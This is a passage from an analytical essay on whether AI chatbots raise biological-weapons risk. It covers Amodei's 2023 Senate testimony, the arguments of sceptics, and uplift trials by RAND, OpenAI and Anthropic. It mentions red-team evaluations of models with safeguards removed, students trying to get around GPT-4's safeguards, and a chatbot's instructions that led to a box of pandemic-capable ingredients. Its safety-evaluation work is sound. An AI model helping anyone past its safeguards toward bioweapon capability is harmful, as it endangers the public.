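When Patel asked him to be more concrete, Amodei said that various people had misunderstood both the testimony and Anthropic's summary. He was not very worried about models giving answers that people could find by searching. He said the models mostly could not yet do the steps where searching fails, and that when they could, they sometimes made things up, which he called "the thing that's keeping us safe".

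Patel then asked Amodei, reasonably, why anyone should believe the new warning. In 2019 OpenAI had held back an earlier language model, GPT-2, over worries about misuse, and Amodei had co-authored the announcement. By 2023 the idea that GPT-2 could have done serious harm looked laughable.

Amodei answered that OpenAI had described the decision as an experiment and had not been sure it was necessary. The aim was to establish a habit of care while nobody knew what was dangerous. He compared it to the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where scientists discussed precautions for recombinant DNA (combining genetic material from different sources) before they knew whether the technique could do serious harm. He thought there was far more evidence by 2023, but said of the two-to-three-year forecast that "it could be 50-50."

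The answer about GPT-2 is reasonable, but it also shows the weakness of precautionary warnings. If people issue them whenever a danger is possible, many will be false alarms, and the public will stop listening. A forecast of a 50 per cent chance that a model could fill in all the missing steps by 2026 is also hard to prove wrong, because either outcome would be consistent with it.

A 50 per cent chance that many more people will be able to carry out a large biological attack justifies spending a lot on precautions, provided they work. In January 2026 Amodei still called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about", according to The New York Times. In June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff (2026), who had attended the hearing, quoted an open letter in which researchers and AI executives said there was "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers would "meaningfully erode".

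### What Amodei asked Congress to do

Amodei recommended three kinds of policy. The first was to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the finished models on companies' servers. He wanted companies like his own to be required to meet strict cybersecurity standards, because safeguards on a public chatbot don't stop someone who has stolen the model behind it.

Amodei also wanted to require new and more powerful models to pass safety tests at regular points during training and again before release, with dangers to national security as the top priority. Outside organisations and government security experts would do some of the testing. The companies had made similar promises to the White House four days earlier, but he wanted a law that applied to every developer and set standards a model must meet before release.

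His third request was for money to improve the tests. He said regulation would be "a rubber stamp" without reliable measurement. He also told senators that developers could not easily discover all of a model's bad behaviour without first releasing it widely, which creates the risk. He suggested funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, and a proposed national resource for AI research.

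In his written testimony he acknowledged that strict standards might substantially slow the development of AI, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". An AI company has a commercial reason not to want that, which is some evidence that he was sincere. But the rules would have slowed his competitors too, and a company that already tests its models may find compulsory testing cheaper than its rivals do.

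### How the senators responded

Five senators attended the hearing, and senators from both parties expressed alarm, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired it, said in his opening remarks that the witnesses' written testimony reinforced the public's nightmares about AI. He praised the White House commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", and wanted a new agency with real powers.

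Blumenthal also made the forecast sound firmer than it was. Before Amodei spoke, Blumenthal said that several witnesses expected some of the most severe dangers, including biological ones, in two years, and that they might come sooner. Amodei had written only of a substantial risk in two to three years if nobody took precautions. The press coverage was dramatic too. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened with a warning about AI overtaking human intelligence sooner than anticipated and helping to produce weapons of mass destruction.

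Much of the hearing, which lasted just over two hours, covered other subjects. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, was more worried about the power of a few large companies. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million and at least 10 per cent of the company, and later about chips made in Taiwan and low-paid workers in Kenya. Amy Klobuchar raised elections, and Marsha Blackburn raised privacy and musicians' livelihoods.

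Blumenthal returned to biology near the end and accepted Anthropic's findings. He said Anthropic had used world-class experts, whereas another company had apparently given the same task to graduate students, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei declined to criticise any company but agreed that the level of expertise had to be very high. In biology, he said, the key had been "to have world experts and to zero in on a few things".

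He was more cautious about writing fixed requirements into law, because a test that everyone trusts can later prove misleading. He compared regulators to people judging aircraft a few years after the invention of flight, who would need rules that could change as they learned why planes crash. He also supported a power to recall AI systems, because he expected at least one to pass its tests and then turn out to be unsafe.

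In the same exchange, Blumenthal described the experts' purpose as finding and reducing the risks "that Claude 2 might raise", and Amodei did not correct him. This suggests that Claude 2 was one of the versions the experts tested, but the remark was a senator's paraphrase and does not show which results came from which version.

Blumenthal also asked whether AI companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines do. All three witnesses nodded. Amodei said Anthropic was trying out a process for sharing its biological findings, more to make other companies aware of them than to inform the public.

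In September, Blumenthal and Hawley released a bipartisan framework for AI legislation, and on 12 September their subcommittee held another hearing on how to turn it into enforceable law, according to Crowell's *Oversight of AI* (2023). That autumn the White House issued an executive order that included instructions to create guardrails on the use of AI to engineer dangerous biological materials. Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons", as Semafor reported. Anthropic was not solely responsible for this attention, since OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, had raised similar concerns. Amodei had told senators that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had done so before the Senate in March.

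### The safeguards, and models nobody can recall

Anthropic reported that fairly simple safeguards helped. It found that training the model to better distinguish harmful uses of biology from harmless ones meaningfully reduced harmful answers. For this it used constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of principles, with one copy of the model helping to train another. Anthropic also added classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to filter out dangerous exchanges. By late July, the public version of its leading model had both safeguards.

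Filters suit this threat because an attacker needs many correct answers in a row. If a filter blocks half the useful answers at random, someone who needs ten of them and asks once for each is about a thousand times less likely to get them all. The benefit is smaller if the person can keep asking, or if the filter consistently misses certain kinds of question. Anthropic published no figures on how many harmful requests its safeguards stopped or how many legitimate ones they blocked, so outsiders could not judge how well the safeguards worked.

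Anthropic also monitored its users and could ban them. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that it had disrupted several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons.

These safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters. Anthropic suspected that attackers could adapt a sufficiently capable open model to produce harmful biological information, even if the adapted model was fairly small. Yoshua Bengio, who also testified, pointed out that adapting an existing model costs very little compared with the roughly $100 million needed to train a large one.

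Amodei told the subcommittee that openly releasing models is usually good for science and that those released so far posed relatively limited risks, but he objected to where the trend was heading. A company that runs its own model can change the model's behaviour or cut off a user who misuses it, but once the weights are public, he said, "it's entirely out of your hands". He thought those who favour open release should have to show how safeguards could survive it.

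Anthropic sells access to a closed model, so limits on open models would have helped its business. Still, a developer can't withdraw a model file that thousands of people have already copied, so a warning that a model is dangerous is much less useful after its release than before.

### Briefings and a box of test tubes

Anthropic gave more detail in private than in public. Amodei told senators that the company had briefed a number of government officials, "all of whom found our results disquieting", and offered any senator a private briefing. The officials' reaction is weak evidence that the unpublished findings were serious, because Anthropic itself reported it and did not name the officials or describe their expertise.

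Casagrande gave a more theatrical warning when he took a box of test tubes to the White House. Esvelt had packed the box after questioning ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law reported that it was slightly larger than a Rubik's Cube and that its dozen tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly.

The demonstration showed that a chatbot could give accurate instructions on a very dangerous subject, including what to buy, and that a person could then obtain the materials. It was probably worth seeing for officials who thought of chatbots as tools for everyday tasks like writing emails. It also raised a question about the companies that sell such materials, one that would matter even without chatbots.

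The ingredients in the test tubes were still unassembled, and assembling them may be the hardest part. Esvelt is a biologist who had warned about such dangers for years, so he could tell correct answers from invented ones better than a beginner could. One success doesn't show how often the chatbot would have failed. No one gave the same task to a second person with only a search engine, so the demonstration didn't measure how much the chatbot had added.

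## Why some biosecurity scholars were not persuaded

Like the test-tube demonstration, the published work with Claude included no comparison with people using only the internet. Some scholars of past weapons programmes also doubted that a shortage of information had held those programmes back.

### Knowledge without a baseline

In November 2023 the anonymous blogger 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science*, a check of the evidence behind a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to release openly, partly because of biological weapons. 1a3orn followed every citation on biological weapons they could find, and asked of each whether the model supplies information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and whether lacking that information is what stops them from making such weapons. For example, keeping a chatbot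 from explaining gunpowder protects nobody, because people can read about it in an encyclopedia. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so there is little point in censoring physics textbooks.

Several citations led back to one experiment, in which about a dozen students with no scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. Esvelt, who had also packed the box of test tubes, co-authored the study. It had no comparison group using a search engine, so it could not show how much the chatbots had added.

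1a3orn considered Anthropic's findings the best of the set and called them "more than zero evidence", but objected that readers had only the company's conclusions. Outsiders could not tell whether the experts had also spent 150 hours searching the internet, or whether the advantage would disappear for someone with textbooks or subscriptions to academic journals.

The objection is correct. Anthropic had already listed the comparison as a next step, and Casagrande conceded the point in December. A partial answer is that the specialists deliberately asked for things they believed were hard to find, so their own sense of what a search turns up served as a rough baseline. That baseline could have been wrong in either direction. A specialist who knows which terms to type may overestimate how easily a beginner would find the same page, or may not know that someone has since posted a free video explaining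 everything.

1a3orn also complained that most of the studies would have produced alarming results whatever the truth was. This criticism applies less well to Gryphon's work, since Casagrande thought the models of a year earlier would probably have looked low-risk.

One author of a second criticised study replied under the post, agreeing that a search-engine group would have made the study more rigorous. But the author argued that the post missed why people use chatbots, which is that a good model is a cheap tutor who can answer questions that a newcomer to a laboratory would otherwise take to a senior graduate student. The author asked whether people who thought chatbots useless to attackers would also bet that they would do almost nothing for drug research over the next three to ten years. 1a3orn replied that if a tool sped up everyone's laboratory work, including terrorists', by 40 per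 cent, the world would probably be better off.

That reply depends on how bad the worst attack could be. 1a3orn was thinking of the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, which killed five people, while several commenters were thinking of a pandemic. Commenters also pointed to a footnote saying that the policy paper did not claim existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention in the post to the difference between current and future models, but noted that the paper called for governments to start acting soon.

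1a3orn said a good argument for restricting open models would need evidence that they supply something people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lacking it is a real obstacle. 1a3orn agreed that if future open models added substantially to the risk of something like covid, that would be part of a good case for banning them.

### How much one missing piece matters

1a3orn imagined that missing knowledge makes up 0.1 per cent of the difficulty of building a weapon and something else makes up the other 99.9 per cent. A perfect chatbot would then remove a thousandth of the difficulty. In this example, difficulties add up, like months of work. But if each obstacle stops most of the people who reach it, removing one can matter a great deal even when the others remain.

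Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, one in ten knows a good bread recipe and one in ten has the skill to work dough. If the two are unrelated, 100 people can bake a good loaf, and giving everyone the recipe raises the number to 1,000. If everyone with the skill already knows the recipe, 1,000 people can already bake the loaf, and sharing the recipe adds no one. The effect of freely available information therefore depends on how many people have the skill but lack the knowledge.

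One commenter on 1a3orn's post, who had a degree in molecular biology, was more worried about trained people who needed only knowledge and motivation than about beginners. Casagrande found that experienced scientists got help with subjects outside their training, which suggests that there are such people in biology.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which presents a test of models' hazardous knowledge, gives two more reasons to measure that knowledge even if materials or equipment are the main obstacle today. Automation and outsourcing may make materials and equipment easier to obtain, and some kinds of knowledge help a person get around the other obstacles. These reasons don't show how large the effect is.

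### What former weapons scientists described

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, doubts that text can supply the missing knowledge at all. She and a colleague interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, including scientists, technicians and managers. She described their accounts in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*.

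Expertise in civilian biology had not carried over easily. One Soviet facility recruited leading scientists from a nearby university, and they still needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. The Americans, who had nobody to train them, told her it took about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

In her most telling case, one Soviet institute designed a weapon and sent another some 400 pages of documents along with a sample. The second institute tried for two years and failed. Its staff then brought in the designers, but even with their help needed three more years to adapt the process to the site, and their product differed from the original. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that any protocol, however detailed, leaves out what its writers know but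 cannot put into words, and that the same limit applies to a chatbot's instructions.

The case is strong evidence against relying on documents, but weaker evidence against chatbots. The staff had 400 pages of documents, but couldn't use them to ask why a batch had failed. When the designers arrived, they could answer questions and work at the bench beside their colleagues. The story doesn't show which of these made the difference. If it was mostly the answers, a good chatbot might replace part of the visit.

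Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks developing biological weapons takes much more than answers, because tacit knowledge doesn't belong only to individuals. A team that has worked together for years knows things that no single member fully knows, and most of that knowledge disappears when the team splits up. How a programme is organised also matters. A secret programme has to keep its people from talking to one another, which also stops them from solving one another's problems. It tends to promote loyal people over able ones. In the South African programme, she said, a dentist ended up in charge of one facility. By her count, only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded in developing biological weapons, and even their success was limited.

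Chatbots may change some of this, because a person who can't safely consult a colleague can still ask one, although the company that runs it may be watching. Her interviewer also wondered whether past groups had failed because they were badly run, in which case a better manager might do better. She replied that secrecy itself pushes programmes to favour loyal people and work behind closed doors, whoever is in charge. With so few programmes to study, it is hard to separate the effects of secrecy from those of bad management.

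Her interviews also suggest that experts' first answers can be unreliable. When she asked former weapons scientists whether a terrorist group could make a particular weapon, they first said that of course it could. She then asked them to go through the process stage by stage. At each stage they remembered something else the group would have to know, and by the end they had changed their minds.

Gryphon also worked stage by stage, and its rubric covered the whole technical pathway. This partly addresses Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's complaint that current assessments concentrate on the first stage, the design of a dangerous agent. But the specialists asked their questions separately, and nobody had to make the answers work together in one place with one set of equipment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards the difficulty of that integration as one of the main reasons bioweapons programmes fail.

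### Whether written advice can replace practice

Gryphon's finding on troubleshooting is the best reply to the argument from tacit knowledge. A specialist rated some of the model's troubleshooting advice at postdoctoral level, and people usually learn to fix a failed procedure from their own mistakes or from a colleague who has made the same ones.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge can be put into words when scientists talk while working side by side, but she objects to treating all of it as a stock of laboratory tips. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) illustrates the problem with a multiple-choice test, built with Gryphon, on "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". The tacit questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, and the troubleshooting questions to anyone who has not tried the procedure. All the models beat 63 per cent, the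 score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80 per cent that experts reached by consensus. The questions are hard and the scores are impressive, but somebody had to write the answers down, so the test can't include anything that people are unable to put into words.

One of her examples, from physics, shows both the value of a tip and its limits. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of the quality of sapphire so good that Western scientists suspected them of making the numbers up. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts the trick, which was to grease the thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. A chatbot could pass that on in one sentence, but the British scientists still needed about a year of practice to match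 the Soviet results.

They kept going partly because they had seen that it could be done. A chatbot's advice doesn't give anyone that assurance, because it is sometimes made up.

Even a technique learned under a good teacher may not work in another laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one delicate preparation step. He mastered it there but could not repeat it back in Belgium. The people involved suspected the local water but never confirmed it.

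Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue instead that safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who successfully carried out complex chemical work and built a bomb. His case is a good counterexample to the idea that nobody can learn dangerous laboratory work alone. However, he worked with chemicals, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living material is much less predictable because it responds to how people handle it and to conditions they may not be able to measure.

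Two studies of beginners found roughly the pattern that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument predicts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues found that access to chatbots did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed a series of laboratory tasks, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported large gains on tasks done at a computer. In the laboratory trial, novices with and without chatbots both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn sterile technique, or what a healthy cell looks like, better by watching someone than by reading text.

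Another result from the trial counts against her. Growing cells in a dish is a standard example of a skill that people learn from a mentor, and the researchers had expected beginners to find it difficult. More than half of the novices with only the internet managed it, with no teacher at all. Some skills that specialists call tacit may just be skills that they happened to learn from a person. (The novices worked in a fully equipped laboratory and nobody asked them to make a weapon, so the result doesn't touch her points about teams and secrecy.)

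Her interviewer had asked whether she would worry about an automated helper that could judge from the look of a dish whether the cells were healthy. She doubted that a machine could make that kind of judgement. By mid-2025 chatbots accepted photographs, and 60 per cent of the trial's chatbot users uploaded images for analysis. Among these beginners, those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

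So text can replace some practice, mainly when the difficulty is knowing what to try next. It helps less when a person can't yet see what has gone wrong, because the chatbot's advice depends on how well they describe the problem. People who already work in a lab can describe it well, which is another reason to expect them to benefit sooner than beginners.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not rule out AI contributing to a biological weapon. She told her interviewer that she would worry about a technology that made living agents behave more predictably, because it would remove a difficulty peculiar to biology. She wants researchers to study chatbots by watching scientists who use AI in real experiments and recording what it helps with, what new problems it causes and how the scientists solve them. She suggests that the National Academies of Sciences or the NIH could do this. She would learn little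 about the threat unless the results covered the whole process of developing a weapon.

### Forecasts that assumed smooth progress

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Semafor in November 2023 that people assume new technologies will develop in a "linear and straightforward" way and forget the difficulties their users face. Officials and experts have been saying since the 1980s that biological weapons are getting easier to make, citing DNA synthesis, then the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and then AI. She thinks that each time, those raising the alarm jumped from a new tool to its worst possible use.

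Part of her explanation is that tools bring problems of their own. Biologists buy kits that are supposed to simplify a procedure, then go online to ask colleagues why the kit has failed, and often find that a colleague's solution doesn't work in their own laboratory. Her university's summary of the interview (George Mason University, 2024) extends this point to AI, which requires new expertise to solve the problems it creates. She also gives the example of Libya, which bought centrifuges for enriching uranium that stayed in their crates because nobody there knew how to operate them.

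Gryphon's comparison with simulated earlier versions of the models is a fair reply to part of this criticism. Casagrande had evidence that the models had already improved, so he wasn't just assuming that they would. He told Semafor that they were "a lot more capable than I thought they would be" at science. But the comparison measured answers to questions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection is about users, and it would stand even if the models improved smoothly.

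The history is also less one-sided than she suggests. Gryphon's earlier estimate of how quickly people with modest skill become able to use new biotechnologies may be right even if she is too, because a technique can become easy long before making a weapon does. The absence of attacks doesn't prove her right either, because very few people want to carry one out. Forecasters also sometimes expect too little progress. Her interviewer mentioned solar panels, which kept getting cheaper even though the International Energy Agency repeatedly expected their price to level off.

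She sensibly proposed collecting predictions about new technologies from the past several decades and measuring how many came true. This record would show whether warnings about biology have been less accurate than other forecasts, and how much to discount the next one. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* gives one reason why the past may be a poor guide here. As biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised, and so less dependent on manual skill, AI could erode the barrier of tacit knowledge even if its effects are not transformative.

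### The 2025 review of the evidence

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a review by thirteen researchers, is the most systematic of the sceptical assessments. It examined whether two threat models were sound and whether the methods for testing them were robust. In the first, a chatbot helps someone gather information and plan an attack. In the second, specialised AI tools for biology help someone design a more dangerous agent. The review concluded that neither kind of system posed an immediate risk and that much of the research was speculative or poorly documented.

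The review tabulates four studies of chatbots, but not the 2023 exercise with Claude. One is the student experiment that 1a3orn criticised for having no search-engine group. Two others compared chatbots with the internet and found no statistically significant uplift. In the fourth, a test of the later model Claude 3, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without enough detail to show whether it was significant. Peppin and colleagues still describe all the comparisons with the internet as non-significant, a slightly stronger claim than their table supports.

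A small study can miss a real effect because the result may not reach statistical significance. Suppose that in the sourdough trial, with twenty people in each group, ten succeed with the search engine and fourteen with the model. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, 20 percentage points, about a quarter of the time. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small. Their evidence better supports the claim that nobody has shown much uplift than the claim that there is little uplift.

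Gryphon took part in three of the four studies, which the review fairly cites as a sign of how narrow the evidence base was. This also means that Gryphon, whose founder was warning senators, had worked on comparisons that found no significant effect.

The review's other main criticism, which resembles Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's, is that getting information is an early step in the long process from a person's intention to the release of an agent. The reviewers knew of no study linking help with information to success at later steps. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. One source was Senate testimony in which Esvelt warned that such weapons could spread. The figure is a small share of the world's population, but it is less reassuring if one person is enough to start a pandemic.

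Some of the reviewers worked at Cohere and Mistral, which develop language models and would have to pay for compulsory testing. Others came from universities and an independent research institute, and anyone can check the argument against the published studies. Later events cast more doubt on the argument than the reviewers' employers do. In June 2025, the review recommended concentrating on models built for biology instead of on all general-purpose ones. A year later, Anthropic was restricting access to a general-purpose model because of what it could do in biology.

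Peppin and colleagues wrote that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility that AI could add to biological risk. For better evidence, they want threat models that specify which system helps which person with which stage, and experiments with proper control groups under realistic conditions. Hong and colleagues' trial, in which 153 novices worked at laboratory benches for eight weeks, came much closer to this standard than any of the four studies in the review.

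## Whether a chatbot helps more than the internet does

The most direct way to find out what a chatbot adds is to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare their work. RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research groups have run such trials. They measured how well people answer biology questions, how good a plan they can write, and what they can do at a laboratory bench. By 2025, models clearly helped beginners answer questions and probably helped them write plans. In the largest laboratory trial, access to a model did not clearly increase the number of people who finished.

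### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, as in the sourdough example, people with similar backgrounds do the same task in the same amount of time. Researchers assign them to the two groups at random. If people could choose, the keenest might all pick the chatbot, and the researchers couldn't tell whether better results came from the chatbot or from keenness. Like the judges of the loaves, the graders don't know who had the chatbot, because a grader who expects chatbots to help may mark those answers more generously. The participants can't be kept from knowing which group they are in, and those without the chatbot may not try as hard.

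Small trials often miss real effects because people differ so much. Suppose four people write plans using only the internet and score 3, 4, 5 and 8 out of 10, while four others have the model and score 4, 5, 6 and 9. The averages are 5 and 6. A t-test gives about a 54 per cent chance of a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. This probability, 0.54, is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant only when it is below 0.05.

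If each group instead had forty people, with ten at each of the same scores, the gap would still be one point, but the p-value would fall to about 0.02. The 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data) runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 4.7 in the small trial, and from a gain of 0.2 to a gain of 1.8 in the large one. "No significant difference" in the small trial would therefore be compatible with a model that raises scores a lot or one that lowers them.

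### RAND's trial of attack plans

RAND ran the first of these trials, using two models that were available in the summer of 2023 but that it did not name. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked twelve teams of three to play attackers and write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had model A and one also had model B. The teams had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Gryphon helped design and run the trial. It supplied 18 of the 45 participants, a total that includes three extra teams, and two of the eight scorers were affiliated with it.

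Four scorers judged whether the biology was feasible and four judged the operational side, or how the attack would be carried out. Both scales ran from 1 to 9. RAND multiplied the two scores and took the square root to get a "viability" score. An attack needs both parts to work, so a plan with 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while one with 3 on both scales gets 3. The scorers graded the plans separately, discussed them at a two-day meeting and then graded them again. Mouton and colleagues describe this procedure in detail but don't mention blinding.

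Teams with a chatbot scored an average of 0.22 points lower for viability (p = 0.64). The published scores imply a 95 per cent range from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The trial is therefore evidence against a large benefit from these models, but it could easily have missed a modest one. The 36 people in the main comparison produced only twelve plans, four of which came from teams without a chatbot.

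Mouton and colleagues concluded more firmly that planning such an attack was beyond that summer's models. The scores alone don't show this, but the chat logs give it some support. The troubling answers the researchers found generally repeated what was already online, and no team produced a workable plan.

The three extra teams suggest that the people mattered more than the chatbot. Two of these teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and their plans came lowest and third lowest of all fifteen, even though they had a model. The third was a team of chatbot specialists without a background in biology, and it scored highest. RAND attributed its success to careful reading of published research instead of help from the model. (This team finished late, so only four people scored its plan, and they did so without the meeting that had lowered the other plans'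 scores by more than half a point on average.)

The public safeguards were also on in RAND's study, while the monitoring and enforcement tools were off in Anthropic's 2023 tests. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. RAND was therefore partly measuring how well refusals worked, whereas Gryphon's experts were trying to find out what Claude could do once someone got past its refusals. RAND's result is compatible with Anthropic's view in July 2023 that the effect was "likely small today".

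### Why Casagrande and RAND reported different results

Casagrande described the same trial to Schumer's forum in December 2023, a few weeks before RAND published its final report. He said the teams with a chatbot had planned the operational aspects of an attack "significantly better", while the scientific aspects were not significantly different. RAND's final figures show no significant difference in either. The table gives the average gap, in points on the 9-point scale, between teams with a chatbot and teams with only the internet.

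| Measure | Model A | Model B | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational feasibility | +0.88 (p = 0.14) | −0.25 (p = 0.56) | +0.31 (p = 0.41) |
| Biological feasibility | −0.50 (p = 0.68) | −1.00 (p = 0.22) | −0.75 (p = 0.37) |
| Viability | +0.12 (p = 0.87) | −0.56 (p = 0.25) | −0.22 (p = 0.64) |

The two accounts agree about the science. They differ partly because Casagrande considered science and operations separately, while RAND gave most weight to the plan's overall viability. In one scenario, the team with model A beat the internet-only team on operations by 4.50 to 3.00 but did so badly on biology (1.25 against 4.25) that its plan was less viable overall. This difference in emphasis doesn't explain why Casagrande called the operational gain significant, because RAND tested that gain separately and found that it wasn't significant.

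Casagrande may have been looking at model A alone. It produced the only sizeable gain in the table, and he spoke of teams with "a frontier LLM", in the singular. The p-value also depends on the test. RAND got 0.14 with a test that treats the teams as unrelated. Comparing each model A team with the internet-only team on the same scenario gives gains of 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5 points, and a test that looks only for an improvement then gives a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. This analysis is defensible, but it is much less convincing when someone has first picked out the best of several results. Mouton and colleagues point out that the two models had four chances to beat the internet, on two measures each, and did so once.

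He may also have seen earlier scores. The scorers revised their grades after the meeting, and a significant gap could have disappeared if they lowered the internet-only teams' grades less than the other teams' grades. The three extra teams are a less likely explanation, because including them shrinks the combined operational gain from 0.31 to about 0.23.

Neither document says which of these happened. RAND's report came later and gives the scores, so its figures should replace Casagrande's December claim. He had called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams.

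### OpenAI's study of experts and students

OpenAI tested many more people on much shorter tasks. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), it recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Each person wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat, and typically took about three hours in all. The tasks were unrelated so that no participant would learn how to complete a whole process.

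Gryphon's specialists wrote the tasks and the marking scheme and trained the participants. A Gryphon virologist then marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert confirmed the marks. Casagrande is a co-author of the study.

GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by an average of 0.88 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and the students' by 0.25. Completeness also rose, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though this may only be because chatbots write at length. None of the differences was statistically significant by the standard OpenAI chose.

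OpenAI had good reason to use that strict standard, because its study made 50 comparisons, across five measures, five tasks and two groups of people. If GPT-4 made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent level would be about 92 per cent. OpenAI used the usual remedy, which is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, so a result counted as significant only if chance would produce it less than once in a thousand times. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It did not say which group it meant, but the experts' gain was much larger.

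OpenAI also argued that this kind of caution is poorly suited to safety tests, because standard methods mainly guard against reporting an effect that isn't there, while a developer looking for danger should worry more about missing one. That is fair, but dropping the correction altogether would make almost every large test raise an alarm. It would be better to choose one main measure in advance and test enough people to detect an effect large enough to matter.

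The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. These figures therefore don't show that GPT-4 helped experts more than students.

The study gives some support to the 2023 claim that models could slightly improve on the internet, at least for trained people. It doesn't support Anthropic's claim that they could also make an attacker faster, because participants with GPT-4 took just as long as those without it. OpenAI also found that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice were easier to find online than it had realised. This strengthens the objection that the 2023 work lacked a baseline, since Gryphon's specialists may also have underestimated what a search could find.

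Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that neither RAND's study nor OpenAI's was conclusive, and that their limitations were most useful as a guide to designing better studies. The later trials improved on them in some ways, by using models without the strictest safeguards, allowing much more time, or moving the work into a laboratory.

### Anthropic's planning trials

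Anthropic has run several small trials in which people with little relevant expertise write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, describes groups of its own staff and of outside participants. Those with one of its two latest models seemed to do better than those with only the internet. But even the best plan written with a model contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

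Anthropic gave much more detailed figures in May 2025 in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten outside participants had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, which had taken over Gryphon's team the year before, graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. The average scores were 25 ± 13 per cent for the internet-only group, 42 ± 11 per cent for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, and 63 ± 13 per cent for the group with Opus 4.

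The strength of this evidence depends on what the ± figures mean, which Anthropic did not define when it gave the scores. If they describe how much individuals differed, then with about nine people in a group, luck is a very unlikely explanation for either gain. If they describe the uncertainty in each average (the standard error), the gain from Opus 4 is borderline and the gain from Sonnet 4 could easily be luck.

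Anthropic divided the average score with the model by the average score with the internet alone, which gave Opus 4 a ratio of 2.53. It had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that five or more would add significant risk. The ratio is unreliable because the internet-only score came from so few people. If that group had averaged 22 per cent instead of 25, the ratio would have been 2.86, above the lower limit. With an average of 25 per cent, a ratio of five was impossible, since even a perfect plan would score only four times as much. Anthropic also had a second test for significant risk, based on raw scores. It was sensible of the company to treat 2.53 as too close to the lower limit to be conclusive, and to tighten its protections.

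Every participant, including those with Opus 4, still made at least one critical mistake. A few months later, Anthropic reported that plans written with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical mistakes than the other plans. These mistakes matter more to a real attacker than the average score does, because a plan that covers most of the steps can still fail completely because of one it misses.

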